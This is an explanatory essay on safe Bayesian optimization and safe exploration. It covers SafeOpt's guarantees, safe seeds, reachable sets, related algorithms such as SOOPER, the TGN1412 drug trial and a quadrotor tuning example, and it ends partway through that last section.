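# What safe Bayesian optimization shows about safe exploration by general learning agents

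## Safe exploration and how the SafeOpt algorithm does it

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm during the learning. It comes up wherever a system improves by acting, as when a robot adjusts its own controller, a clinic searches for the right treatment, or a program learns to run part of a power grid. Such a system learns little from actions whose results it can already predict, so it has to try some whose results are uncertain, and some of those do damage.

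Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but that help an agent learn about its environment. They pointed out that exploration can do only limited harm in a video game, while a robot helicopter can crash into the ground. Common exploration rules do not try to avoid dangerous actions. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats every untried action as though it were a good one. More sophisticated rules could do even more harm, because they follow a single exploratory plan over many steps, and a bad plan followed consistently can do more damage than random mistakes.

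Engineers often deal with this problem by hard-coding which outcomes the system must avoid. A helicopter that is learning to fly, for example, might have an override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, but they doubted it would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where far more can go wrong. One of the more principled approaches they surveyed gives the system a separate safety function whose value should stay within limits with high probability.

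Safe Bayesian optimization takes this approach. Ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a system when trials are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, uses the model to pick the next setting, runs that trial and repeats. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that used it on physical hardware. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the safe version in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, is designed to improve a system while keeping every trial above a safety threshold with high probability.

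That is an unusually strong guarantee for machine learning. A general learning agent learns while acting in an open environment, with no fixed short list of settings to choose from. How much of the guarantee could hold for such an agent depends on what the guarantee assumes. The assumptions are easiest to see by working through the algorithm.

### What counts as safe

Researchers use the word "safe" for several different goals. SafeOpt has the strictest one, that no trial should ever be unsafe. Stenger and colleagues reserve the name safe Bayesian optimization for this case. They give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical point, either during tuning or afterwards.

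Other methods accept a few unsafe trials. Some set a failure budget, which is a fixed number of violations the algorithm is allowed. SAFE-BOCP, introduced in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), makes no assumptions about the safety function, but it permits violations at a rate that the user can set as low as desired but not to zero. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) observed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that a robot crash may be no worse than an unsuccessful run, in which case allowing a few crashes permits bolder exploration and leads to a better result. In medicine, each failure would mean a harmed patient.

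The weakest safety goal applies only to the final answer. For example, an engineer who wants a controller that uses little energy also has to limit its tracking error, since a controller that does nothing would use the least energy. Constrained Bayesian optimization requires the final controller to respect this limit but lets the algorithm try controllers that break it during the search, so there is no limit on the damage done while learning.

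Amodei and colleagues wanted exploratory actions not to have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Under that definition, enough learning can justify some harm. SafeOpt instead rules out any trial below the safety threshold, however much could be learned from it.

### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

Suppose a system has one adjustable setting x, and f(x) is the value of the safety function at x. An operator tries a few settings and gets a slightly noisy reading of f(x) each time. Those readings give no information about untried settings unless the values of f at different settings are related.

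A Gaussian process is a statistical model of such a relation. It predicts an unknown function at untried points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The user first chooses a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for how strongly the values at x and x′ go together, which usually falls off as the two settings get further apart. After t readings y, the model gives every setting x a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

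μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tried setting, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise.

With a single noise-free reading y, and a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, the formulas simplify to μ = k·y and σ² = 1 − k². For example, suppose the kernel is bell-shaped with a length scale of 0.2, and the reading is 0.5 at x = 0.2. At x = 0.3 the kernel value is about 0.88, so the prediction is 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.47. At x = 0.6 the kernel value is about 0.14, so the prediction is 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.99, almost the same as before the reading.

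From μ and σ, the algorithm builds a confidence interval at every setting x, from a lower bound ℓ(x) to an upper bound u(x), by going some multiple of σ below and above μ. The multiple must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true f at every setting and after every trial simultaneously, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks. An interval that is right 95% of the time at one setting is not enough, because the algorithm uses the intervals at all settings after every trial, and a single wrong interval can lead to an unsafe trial. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, this guarantee is for a fixed but unknown f, so the only randomness is the noise in the readings.

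No multiple can achieve this for arbitrary functions. SafeOpt assumes that f has a limited RKHS norm, a measure of a function's total complexity relative to the chosen kernel. Very roughly, a function with a small norm is one that the kernel can build without strain. If B is an upper limit on the squared norm, it is enough to take the square root of

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

as the multiple, where γₜ is the most information that t readings could possibly give about the function. Sui and colleagues took this formula over from earlier work on ordinary Bayesian optimization. It is very cautious. With B = 1, γₜ = 5, δ = 0.05 and ten trials, the interval extends more than 400 standard deviations in each direction. Practitioners mostly replace the formula with a fixed multiple such as 2 or 3, which, as Fiedler and colleagues showed, costs them the guarantee.

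### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Before the first trial, the user must supply a finite set D of possible settings with a distance d between any two of them, a kernel, a threshold h, a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant L. The safe seed is one or more settings that the user already knows are safe. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance, so with L = 2, a move of 0.1 changes f by at most 0.2.

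Each round then goes as follows.

1. SafeOpt computes the confidence interval at every setting and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so that the intervals can tighten but never widen.
2. It enlarges the safe set, the collection of settings certified so far. A setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. In words, even if f at x is as low as the evidence allows, and even if it falls as steeply as L allows all the way to x′, it is still at or above the threshold when it gets there.
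3. It marks the expanders, the safe settings whose further measurement might enlarge the safe set. The test has the same form, with the upper bound in place of the lower one: u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the set.
4. It marks the maximizers, the safe settings that might still turn out to be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound anywhere in the safe set.
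5. Among all expanders and maximizers it tries the one with the widest interval, takes the reading and updates the model.

The algorithm can stop when the widest of these intervals is narrower than some tolerance ε. It then returns the setting with the highest lower bound.

SafeOpt differs from ordinary Bayesian optimization in that it tries only settings in the safe set and includes expanders among them. A standard algorithm such as GP-UCB always tries the setting with the highest upper bound anywhere in D, which is often where the model has the least data. Sui and colleagues also tested SAFE-UCB, which picks the highest upper bound within the safe set but can get stuck. Settings at the edge of the safe set tend to have poor values, so a method that looks only for good values tends not to measure them, even though those measurements are what expand the safe set.

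In the 2015 version, f is both the quantity to maximize and the quantity to keep above the threshold. This suits a clinic that wants a strong muscle response and must avoid very weak ones. In other applications, performance and safety are different quantities, so a later version, SafeOpt-MC, uses separate functions for safety. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes SafeOpt-MC as certifying a setting when that setting's own lower bound is above the threshold, without using a Lipschitz constant. Sui and colleagues had already noted that SafeOpt could certify settings this way, and that doing so made the choice of L matter less but increased the number of trials in their theorem.

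### The reachable set and the 2015 theorem

A method that moves only in certified steps cannot get everywhere. Sui and colleagues worked out how far it can get by imagining an algorithm that learns f to within an error of ε at every setting it is allowed to try. Starting from a set S of safe settings, such an algorithm can certify in one step

R(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

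Repeating the same operation on its result until it adds no new settings gives the reachable set, the largest set that can be certified by starting from the safe seed and moving in certified steps. An algorithm that knows f only to within ε and can extrapolate only with L cannot certify any setting outside this set. The natural target is therefore the best setting within the reachable set, which may be much worse than the best setting overall.

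The theorem assumes that L is a Lipschitz constant of f, that the squared RKHS norm of f is at most B, that the noise is bounded and has mean zero, and that the seed is nonempty and contains only safe settings. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold: every trial x satisfies f(x) ≥ h, and after a finite number of trials t*, the setting that SafeOpt would return has a value within ε of the best in the reachable set.

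The probability applies to the whole run, so with δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty should contain any unsafe trial, however long the runs are. The number of trials t* is the smallest for which t*/(βγ) reaches a constant times (N + 1)/ε², where β and γ come from the confidence bounds at time t* and N is the number of settings in the reachable set under error-free measurement. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, and because β and γ also grow with time, t* more than quadruples.

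The guarantee covers f(x), the underlying value at a setting, not each noisy outcome. This doesn't affect safety if the noise comes only from the measuring instrument. But if what happens to a patient really varies from day to day, a trial with f(x) slightly above the threshold can still go badly. Stenger and colleagues apply the safety requirement to the noisy outcome itself, which is more demanding.

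### A worked example

A simple example of the mechanism has one setting x between 0 and 2, a threshold h = 0, a Lipschitz constant L = 2 and measurement errors of at most 0.1. A reading y at x guarantees that the true value there is at least y − 0.1, so no Gaussian process is needed for this bound. LoSBO, a variant of SafeOpt from Fiedler and colleagues, certifies a setting x′ as safe if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where E is the largest possible error and d is the distance between settings.

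The safe seed is x = 0.2. The first trial there gives a reading of 0.5, so the true value is at least 0.4. At a slope of 2, the function needs a distance of 0.2 to fall from 0.4 to zero, so every point up to x = 0.4 is safe. The next trial can be at x = 0.4, and the same calculation then applies there.

| Trial at | Reading | True value is at least | Distance covered | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
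| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| 0.825 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.825 |

The table shows only the trials that extend the boundary to the right. SafeOpt would also run some trials at the left end, where a maximum might lie. The steps get longer while the safety margin (the height of f above the threshold) grows, and shorter as f falls towards the threshold.

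The setting 0.7 shows the difference between expanders and maximizers. It gave a reading of 0.3, so its true value is at most 0.4. The true value at the setting 0.4 is at least 0.6, so 0.7 cannot be the best setting and is not a maximizer. But if the true value at 0.7 were 0.4, every setting up to 0.9 could be certified as safe, beyond the current limit of 0.8. So 0.7 is still an expander, and measuring it again may be worthwhile.

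Suppose the true function reaches zero at 0.85, dips to −0.1 at 0.9, returns to zero at 0.95 and climbs to 0.85 at x = 1.4, which is compatible with the readings and with L = 2. The setting 1.4 is safe and better than 0.4, where the true value is 0.7, but the algorithm never finds it. On the evidence in the table, the value at 1.4 could be as low as −1.15. More readings at the edge do not help much, because even error-free measurement would extend the safe set only as far as 0.85. One very good reading on the left cannot certify a jump across the gap either. A certificate covers every setting within a certain distance, so one that reached past 0.95 would also cover 0.9, which is unsafe, and that cannot happen as long as L is correct.

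In this example the unsafe gap is only 0.1 wide. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same limitation with two separate safe regions, where SafeOpt starts in one and cannot reach the better optimum in the other.

### Why every trial is safe, and what the proof needs

The safety half of the result has a short proof by induction, which Fiedler and colleagues give for the bounded-error rule. The claim is that at every stage each setting in the safe set has a value of at least h. Before the first trial the safe set is the safe seed, and the claim holds by assumption. Suppose that it holds up to some point, and that a trial at x gives the reading y. Since the error is at most E,

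f(x) ≥ y − E.

Since f changes by at most L per unit of distance, every other setting x′ satisfies

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′).

The algorithm adds x′ only if the last expression is at least h. So f(x′) ≥ h, and the claim also holds for the enlarged set. Every trial comes from the safe set, so every trial is safe.

SafeOpt uses the lower bound ℓ(x) in place of y − E. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the lower bounds in a run are correct at the same time. The same argument then applies, but it proves nothing about runs in which any bound is wrong.

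The rule for choosing the next trial does not appear in the proof at all. Expanders and maximizers decide how quickly the algorithm finds something good, and any other rule for picking settings from the safe set would be just as safe. LoSBO exploits this by leaving the Gaussian process to steer the search while safety rests on L and E alone. What does appear in the proof is a set of conditions:

- There is a safe seed. The induction has no first step without one. This has not changed since 2015: the algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the usual confidence bounds with new ones, but its guarantee still starts from a non-empty set of safe parameters.
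- Each trial returns a measurement of the safety function, and the user can state the threshold in advance. The number y has to be a reading of the same quantity that must stay above h, with an error of limited size. A kind of harm that does not affect y has no place in the inequalities.
- The smoothness of the function is known. L has to be an actual number, available before the first trial and valid between any two settings. SafeOpt's confidence bounds need the number B as well.
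- The options form a fixed and fairly small set. The distance d(x, x′) has to exist for every pair of settings before the search begins. Smallness matters less for safety than for getting anywhere, since SafeOpt computes an interval for every member of D in every round, and the number of trials in the theorem grows with the number of reachable settings.
- Trials leave no trace on later ones. The proof takes a reading from one round and uses it to certify a trial in a later round, which is valid only if f is still the same function.

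Stenger and colleagues explain how controller tuning can meet this last condition even though a robot's actions change its position. The engineer fixes the controller's structure and treats one complete run as one trial. In their example, a cart balances a pole for 30 seconds, and the run yields a single score for the controller's parameters. The movement happens inside the trial, so the optimizer deals only with a static function of usually fewer than ten parameters. Sui and colleagues chose the condition deliberately, contrasting it with earlier work on agents whose actions do change their situation, where safety meant being able to recover from any state visited. They wrote that the problem in that earlier work is more general, but that feasible safe policies do not always exist for it and that its algorithms are far more complex and lack convergence guarantees.

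They also wrote that with no assumptions about f, "this is clearly a hopeless task", since one would not even know where to start. In the example on the line, there would be no first trial without the seed. Without L or some replacement for it, the reading of 0.5 at 0.2 would be evidence only about 0.2.

### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues tried SafeOpt on three problems, each time against GP-UCB and SAFE-UCB.

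In the first experiment, the researchers drew 100 synthetic functions at random from a Gaussian process over a 50 by 50 grid, and for each function they ran 100 trials from each of 100 safe seeds. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely sampled a value below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so regularly. SafeOpt also came closer on average to the best reachable value than SAFE-UCB, which sometimes failed to expand past low-valued settings at the boundary. GP-UCB found values better than the best reachable one, which a safe algorithm has to give up when the best setting lies outside the reachable set. The researchers were checking the theory where its assumptions hold, so the functions came from the same kind of model that the algorithm used, and they estimated L from the slopes of other functions drawn from that model.

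The second test was film recommendation, using a public dataset of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below a threshold, the average of all ratings. The similarity between films came from other users' ratings. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which that user had given the top rating. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below it. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

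The third problem had motivated the work. Electrodes implanted along the spine can activate the leg muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries, and the strength of the response depends on which electrodes act as cathode and anode. Bad configurations are often painful and set back rehabilitation. The safety function was the measured muscle activity. GP-UCB quickly violated the safety threshold, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

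In this last test, the researchers fitted the kernel to data from 351 earlier stimulations covering 126 distinct configurations. The smoothness that let SafeOpt use one stimulation as evidence about another therefore came from stimulations that it had not chosen and whose safety it had not guaranteed. Fiedler and colleagues add that the 2015 paper does not report its exact settings, and they infer from the descriptions that its experiments used some rule of thumb for the width of the confidence bounds instead of the theorem's formula. The tests are good evidence that the procedure behaves well when the model fits, but weaker evidence that a user could set up such a model for a new problem without first running unprotected trials.

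*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduced StageOpt, a variant that first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. A patient with tetraplegia went through 564 stimulation trials in gripping experiments over ten weeks. The algorithm sampled no unsafe pattern, and after around 400 trials it had found stimulation that clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. The experiments involved only one patient, and the algorithm chose only the electrode patterns, while the researchers searched stimulation frequency and amplitude exhaustively within a narrow range.

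## Starting from something known to be safe

SafeOpt's safety proof assumes that the seed points the user supplies are safe. If the user is wrong, the first trial can do harm.

### What counts as a safe seed

A safe seed is a point where the user knows, before the first trial, that the safety function is at or above the threshold. This must be true in the circumstances where learning will take place, because the safety function describes the system the user is tuning now, not a similar system or the same system a year ago.

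The theorem's failure probability δ covers misleading noise in the readings, but not a mistake about the seed. If a user is 90% sure that the seed is safe and sets δ to 0.05, the probability that the run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises that bound to just under 90%. A trial at the seed would show whether it is safe, but if the seed is unsafe, so is the trial.

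A system's default action, which is whatever it does when nobody chooses otherwise, can be mistaken for a safe seed. Engineers may have picked it because it is cheap or fast. Sometimes the default does qualify. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by two researchers at Ericsson, takes its starting antenna configurations from expert knowledge, such as current deployment practice. These can serve as seeds because operators already know what coverage they give.

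A policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) may not be safe either, even if it has caused no harm so far. A policy that does harm in 3% of its runs has about a 5% chance of causing none in 100 runs. The circumstances of past runs may also differ from those in which the agent will learn.

A test environment, such as a simulator or a sealed-off copy of a computer system, is a good place to experiment because it limits the damage a bad action can do, provided that it really is sealed. But an action may be harmless there only because there is nothing to damage, so a harmless result in the test environment does not make the action a safe seed outside it.

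### How the seed limits what learning can reach

The location of the seed settings matters more than their number. In the earlier worked example, the algorithm started from a seed at 0.2 and could not cross an unsafe gap to the better setting 1.4. Adding 1.4 to the seed would let it explore on both sides of the gap. Adding 0.7 instead would save a few trials but would not enlarge the reachable set, because the algorithm can already reach 0.7 from 0.2.

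The Ericsson researchers' algorithm, CoSBO, borrows data from other antennas to try to get more starting regions. Testing one antenna configuration can take up to a day, so a search that gets stuck wastes a lot of time. CoSBO looks for the antenna that behaves most like the new one on a parameter already measured for both, such as beam width. It then copies ten of that antenna's data points for the parameter being tuned, such as tilt, into the new antenna's model. In one simulated run, the copied data opened up three separate safe regions.

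But those regions are based on another antenna's readings. The researchers warn that a poorly matched antenna reduces the benefit. It could also make the certificates wrong, because the copied data include readings of the safety function.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, instead required a richer seed. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, first picks settings at random from the seed for a fixed number of rounds and measures both performance and safety. In each later round, it considers only settings whose lower confidence bound on safety is at or above the threshold, and tries the one with the highest upper confidence bound on performance. It does not need a Lipschitz constant.

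In the first phase, the algorithm has to learn enough about the safety function to judge settings far from the seed. Suppose safety depends linearly on two adjustable quantities a and b, so that g = θ₁a + θ₂b with θ₁ and θ₂ unknown. Repeated measurements at two safe settings are enough to estimate both coefficients, as long as one setting is not a multiple of the other. The algorithm can then estimate g everywhere. The same reasoning applies when g is a polynomial. The safe settings can then fall into separate regions, but once the algorithm has learned the coefficients, it can move to a safe region on the other side of an unsafe gap.

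In general, the seed must contain at least as many suitably different settings as the kernel has independent components. For a linear kernel, this is the number of adjustable quantities. For a quadratic kernel, it is 6 settings with two quantities and 66 with ten. The common bell-shaped kernel has infinitely many components, so Amani and colleagues approximate it with a finite number. The seed then needs on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d settings, where d is the number of quantities, T the number of trials and ε a small safety margin. With T = 500 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 160 settings for two quantities and almost a million for five.

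In return, the theorem compares the algorithm with the best of all settings that exceed the threshold by at least ε, whereas SafeOpt's theorem compares SafeOpt only with the best setting in the reachable set.

Amani and colleagues tested this on synthetic problems with 100 possible settings and 500 rounds. When the seed was large enough, SGP-UCB beat SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, whose reachable sets did not include the best setting. SGP-UCB did badly when the seed was small, and StageOpt did comparatively well when it was medium-sized. The researchers stopped the first phase once the safe region had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most, rather than running it for the length their theory prescribes.

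A larger seed is also more likely to include a setting that the user wrongly believes is safe. If each of 66 seed settings has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is almost a half. SGP-UCB draws at random from the whole seed, so in a long first phase it would probably try an unsafe setting if the seed contained one.

### Doing nothing

SafeOpt treats inaction as one more setting with its own value of the safety function, and that value can be below the threshold. Doing nothing is therefore not always a safe seed. A healthy volunteer who takes no drug suffers no side effects, and a parked car does not run anyone over. But an aircraft in flight with nobody at the controls will eventually get into trouble, and a patient with a spreading infection gets worse without treatment.

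The aircraft still has a seed, a setting known to be safe, because pilots know how to hold it in level flight. But if every option for the patient, including no treatment, might well fail, then there is no seed and SafeOpt's theorem does not apply.

A doctor could get around this by moving the threshold, so that "safe" means "no worse than leaving the patient untreated". Giving no treatment is then a safe seed by definition. But this guarantee is much weaker, because it allows trials in which the patient deteriorates, as long as they deteriorate no more than they would have without treatment. The algorithm cannot determine whether that is medically and ethically acceptable.

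### The TGN1412 trial

The first human trial of a new drug is a good test of what it means to know that something is safe. On 13 March 2006, a clinical trials unit in London gave volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells through a receptor called CD28. Its developer, TeGenero, had derived the first human dose from experiments on monkeys. According to the review *TGN1412*, cynomolgus monkeys had received 50 mg per kilogram of body weight per week for four weeks without observed adverse effects.

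*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six healthy men then received 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the weekly dose the monkeys had tolerated, and two others received a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction. Within 12 to 16 hours, they were critically ill, with lung injury, kidney failure and a dangerous disorder of blood clotting. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. All six survived, though *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, notes that some suffered permanent injury.

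The UK government appointed an expert group to investigate. The group found no evidence that anything other than the drug's action on its intended target had caused the reaction, according to Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The observation about the monkeys was correct, but the inference from monkeys to humans was wrong.

TeGenero assumed that humans would react to the drug much as monkeys did, though perhaps more strongly. Dividing the dose by 500 protects well against a stronger reaction, but much less against a different kind of reaction. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* explains that in the animal models, the activated T cells quickly brought out other immune cells that damped the response. The men's immune systems instead released a flood of inflammatory signalling molecules. Scientists needed six years to work out why the animal data had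 not predicted this. *Living in LALA land?* mentions two explanations: CD28 does not appear on the same cells in the same way in the two species, and researchers had underestimated the role of a second set of receptors, which bind the stem of the antibody. Later laboratory tests on human blood cells indicated that the men had received close to the most stimulating dose possible.

So 50 mg per kilogram was a safe seed for experiments on monkeys. For humans, the only dose known to be safe was zero, and the developers had used data from another species to choose the size of the step from zero to 0.1 mg per kilogram.

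According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the expert group recommended that in trials of this type one person should get the first dose and no one else should get it until any reaction has had time to develop. In the London trial, the infusions had started ten minutes apart. The first symptom, a headache, came at least 50 minutes after a man's infusion, when most of the others had already had theirs. Waiting would probably have spared five of the six men, though it would not have made the dose safe. The group also suggested that it may be better to test drugs that affect the immune system on patients first. The developers had chosen healthy volunteers partly because they expected them to be at less risk.

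### Where a learning agent could get a seed

For a drug dose, the seed can be a single setting. For an agent whose actions change its situation, the seed has to be a policy, because whether an action is safe depends on the situation. Braking, for example, is safe on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind.

People can demonstrate a safe policy for the agent to copy. The agent then learns about the situations the demonstrators got into, but little about the ones they avoided. A manoeuvre that is safe for a skilled driver may also be unsafe for a clumsy imitator. Engineers can also write a backup controller, such as a routine that stops a robot when it gets too close to something. A simple routine is easier to check than a learned policy, but it works only if there is a safe state nearby to retreat to, which a robot on a factory floor usually has and an aircraft in flight does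 not.

The agent could also learn a cautious policy in advance, from recorded data or in a simulator, with a penalty for going where the data or simulator is unreliable. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from such a policy, which they call a prior. One of them, Andreas Krause, also co-invented SafeOpt.

**What SOOPER assumes.** Each action has a cost, a number that measures harm, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays within a fixed budget. (The theory gives later costs less weight.) Before learning starts, the agent has a set of models of its environment, all compatible with what it knows. The prior policy must stay within the budget in every one of these models, and the true environment must be among them. The prior policy's expected cost from every state must also be no higher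 than that of the best policy that respects the budget. The theory further assumes well-behaved random noise, known Lipschitz constants for the environment, the reward and the cost, and a known limit on the RKHS norm of the environment's dynamics.

At every step of SOOPER, the learning policy proposes an action. The algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and then hands over to the prior. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior acts. For example, if the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and we ignore the weighting of later costs, an action with an estimate of 5 goes ahead, while one with an estimate of 7 triggers the prior. The estimate includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, so the prior takes over early at first and less often as the model improves.

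The learning policy practises inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have to take over, and the policy gets only the reward that the prior is expected to earn from that point. The policy therefore does better if it finds routes that beat the prior without the prior having to take over. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. A second theorem bounds the total reward that the agent loses over N episodes by learning instead of following the best safe policy from the start. The bound grows more slowly than N when the environment is regular enough, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

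This kind of safety is weaker than SafeOpt's. A policy with an expected cost of 9 and a budget of 10 counts as safe even if an occasional episode costs 50. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees about particular states as an open problem. They also leave open how to learn from one continuous run, since SOOPER relies on resetting the agent after each episode.

| Algorithm | What the seed must be | What the theorem compares the result with |
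|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | At least one safe setting | Best setting in the reachable set |
| SGP-UCB | Enough varied safe settings to determine the safety function | Best setting that clears the threshold by a margin ε |
| SOOPER | A policy within the cost budget in every plausible model, and cautious from every state | Best policy within the budget |

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained priors in environments that differed from the ones in which the agent then had to learn, for example in the length of a pole it had to swing upright. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. It also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the priors were trained without such disturbances.

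One experiment compared a learned prior with a hand-written backup on a simulated robot that had to reach a target half the usual size. With the backup, which simply braked the robot, the agent stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than with a prior trained on the larger target. Two versions that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. Here the prior helped the agent learn the task as well as stay safe.

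The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The cost of hitting a tyre grew with the car's speed, so a light touch added little. In five repetitions, SOOPER reached roughly twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

These are good results for a real machine, but they do not test the theorem directly. The practical version replaces the theory's confidence bounds with the disagreement among several neural networks, and the researchers found this uncertainty estimate reliable in their tasks. They also used a car in a small arena, where they could list in advance everything that counted as harm.

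### Whether the knowledge can come from anywhere else

An algorithm like SafeOpt cannot establish its own seed, so the knowledge has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier trials without a guarantee, other people's experience, a theory, or an analogy with a similar system. In a second hardware experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on 25,000 steps of data, or about ten minutes of driving, which they recorded by driving the real car with the policy from the simulator. So the second prior depended on the first, the first on the simulator, and the simulator on what engineers already knew about cars. On this argument, safe exploration algorithms extend knowledge that somebody already has, and they cannot replace the unprotected learning that produced it.

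People and institutions already know a great deal about what is safe. A seed only has to be safe, not good, and most established fields have safe, routine ways of doing things, such as standard doses in hospitals and standard configurations for network operators. Much of this knowledge came from past accidents, which a new agent does not have to repeat. An agent that can read manuals and incident reports might start with more of this knowledge than any one person has.

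The reply is convincing for familiar work in familiar conditions, but weaker for anything new. The developers of TGN1412 had animal data, an accepted method for calculating a first dose and the approval of regulators, but nobody had ever given the drug to a human. The reply is also weaker when the agent does a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. A procedure for approving refunds may be safe when an employee follows it twenty times a day, because the employee notices when something looks odd. The employee's record does not show that the procedure is safe for a program that follows it twenty thousand times a day. A mentor whom the agent can consult as it learns could fill some of these gaps, one situation at a time.

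## Measuring safety directly

Besides a safe seed, SafeOpt needs a measurement of the safety function at every trial. An engineer tuning a chemical reactor can get one from a thermometer. Harms that nobody has thought of, or that appear only years later, are much harder to measure.

### What a useful reading requires

A system can meet some of these requirements without the others:

1. Somebody has identified the hazard.
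2. Somebody has expressed it as a number, with a threshold below which things are unacceptable.
3. The learner observes this number at every trial.
4. The observation comes before the harm.

A company may know that a rude chatbot damages customer goodwill but have no agreed way to measure goodwill. A hospital can count patients' falls, but only those that somebody reports. A bank can measure its fraud losses exactly, but it may not learn of a fraudulent payment until weeks after making it.

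SafeOpt measures f(x) only after trying x, so a measurement cannot protect the trial that produced it. Only earlier measurements at similar settings can do that. They must therefore show that danger is near while every trial so far is still harmless.

### Why the size of the margin matters

In the earlier worked example, the algorithm's steps shrank as the readings fell towards the threshold of zero. If the sensor had reported only whether the value was above zero, it would have given the same answer every time, and the algorithm would have had no basis for taking smaller steps at 0.8 than at 0.4.

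SafeOpt's certification rule cannot work with a signal that only records whether a disaster happened. Suppose the settings are evenly spaced in a row, and the safety function is 1 where nothing goes wrong and 0 where there is a disaster. Somewhere a setting with value 1 sits next to one with value 0, so the Lipschitz constant must be large enough to allow that drop. The same constant applies everywhere, so it allows the function to fall from 1 to 0 between any two neighbours, and the rule can never certify a neighbour of the seed.

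An operator could turn the yes-or-no signal into a number by estimating how often each setting causes a disaster. But to be 95% confident that a setting causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 trials, the operator needs about 3,000 trials without one. If the setting is unsafe, the operator finds out from disasters that happen during the trials.

### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) described the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to move one metre along one axis and stop. The controller set the drone's tilt by adding a multiple of the drone's distance from the target to a multiple of its speed. SafeOpt tuned these two multipliers, called gains. Separate controllers handled the other directions.

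The hazard was an unstable controller, which could crash the drone. In each trial, the drone flew for five seconds while overhead cameras tracked its position, speed, tilt and rotation. The score penalised the drone at every moment for being off target, moving, tilting or using control effort. Unstable controllers usually score much worse than stable ones over a long enough flight, so the researchers treated a low score as a sign of danger.

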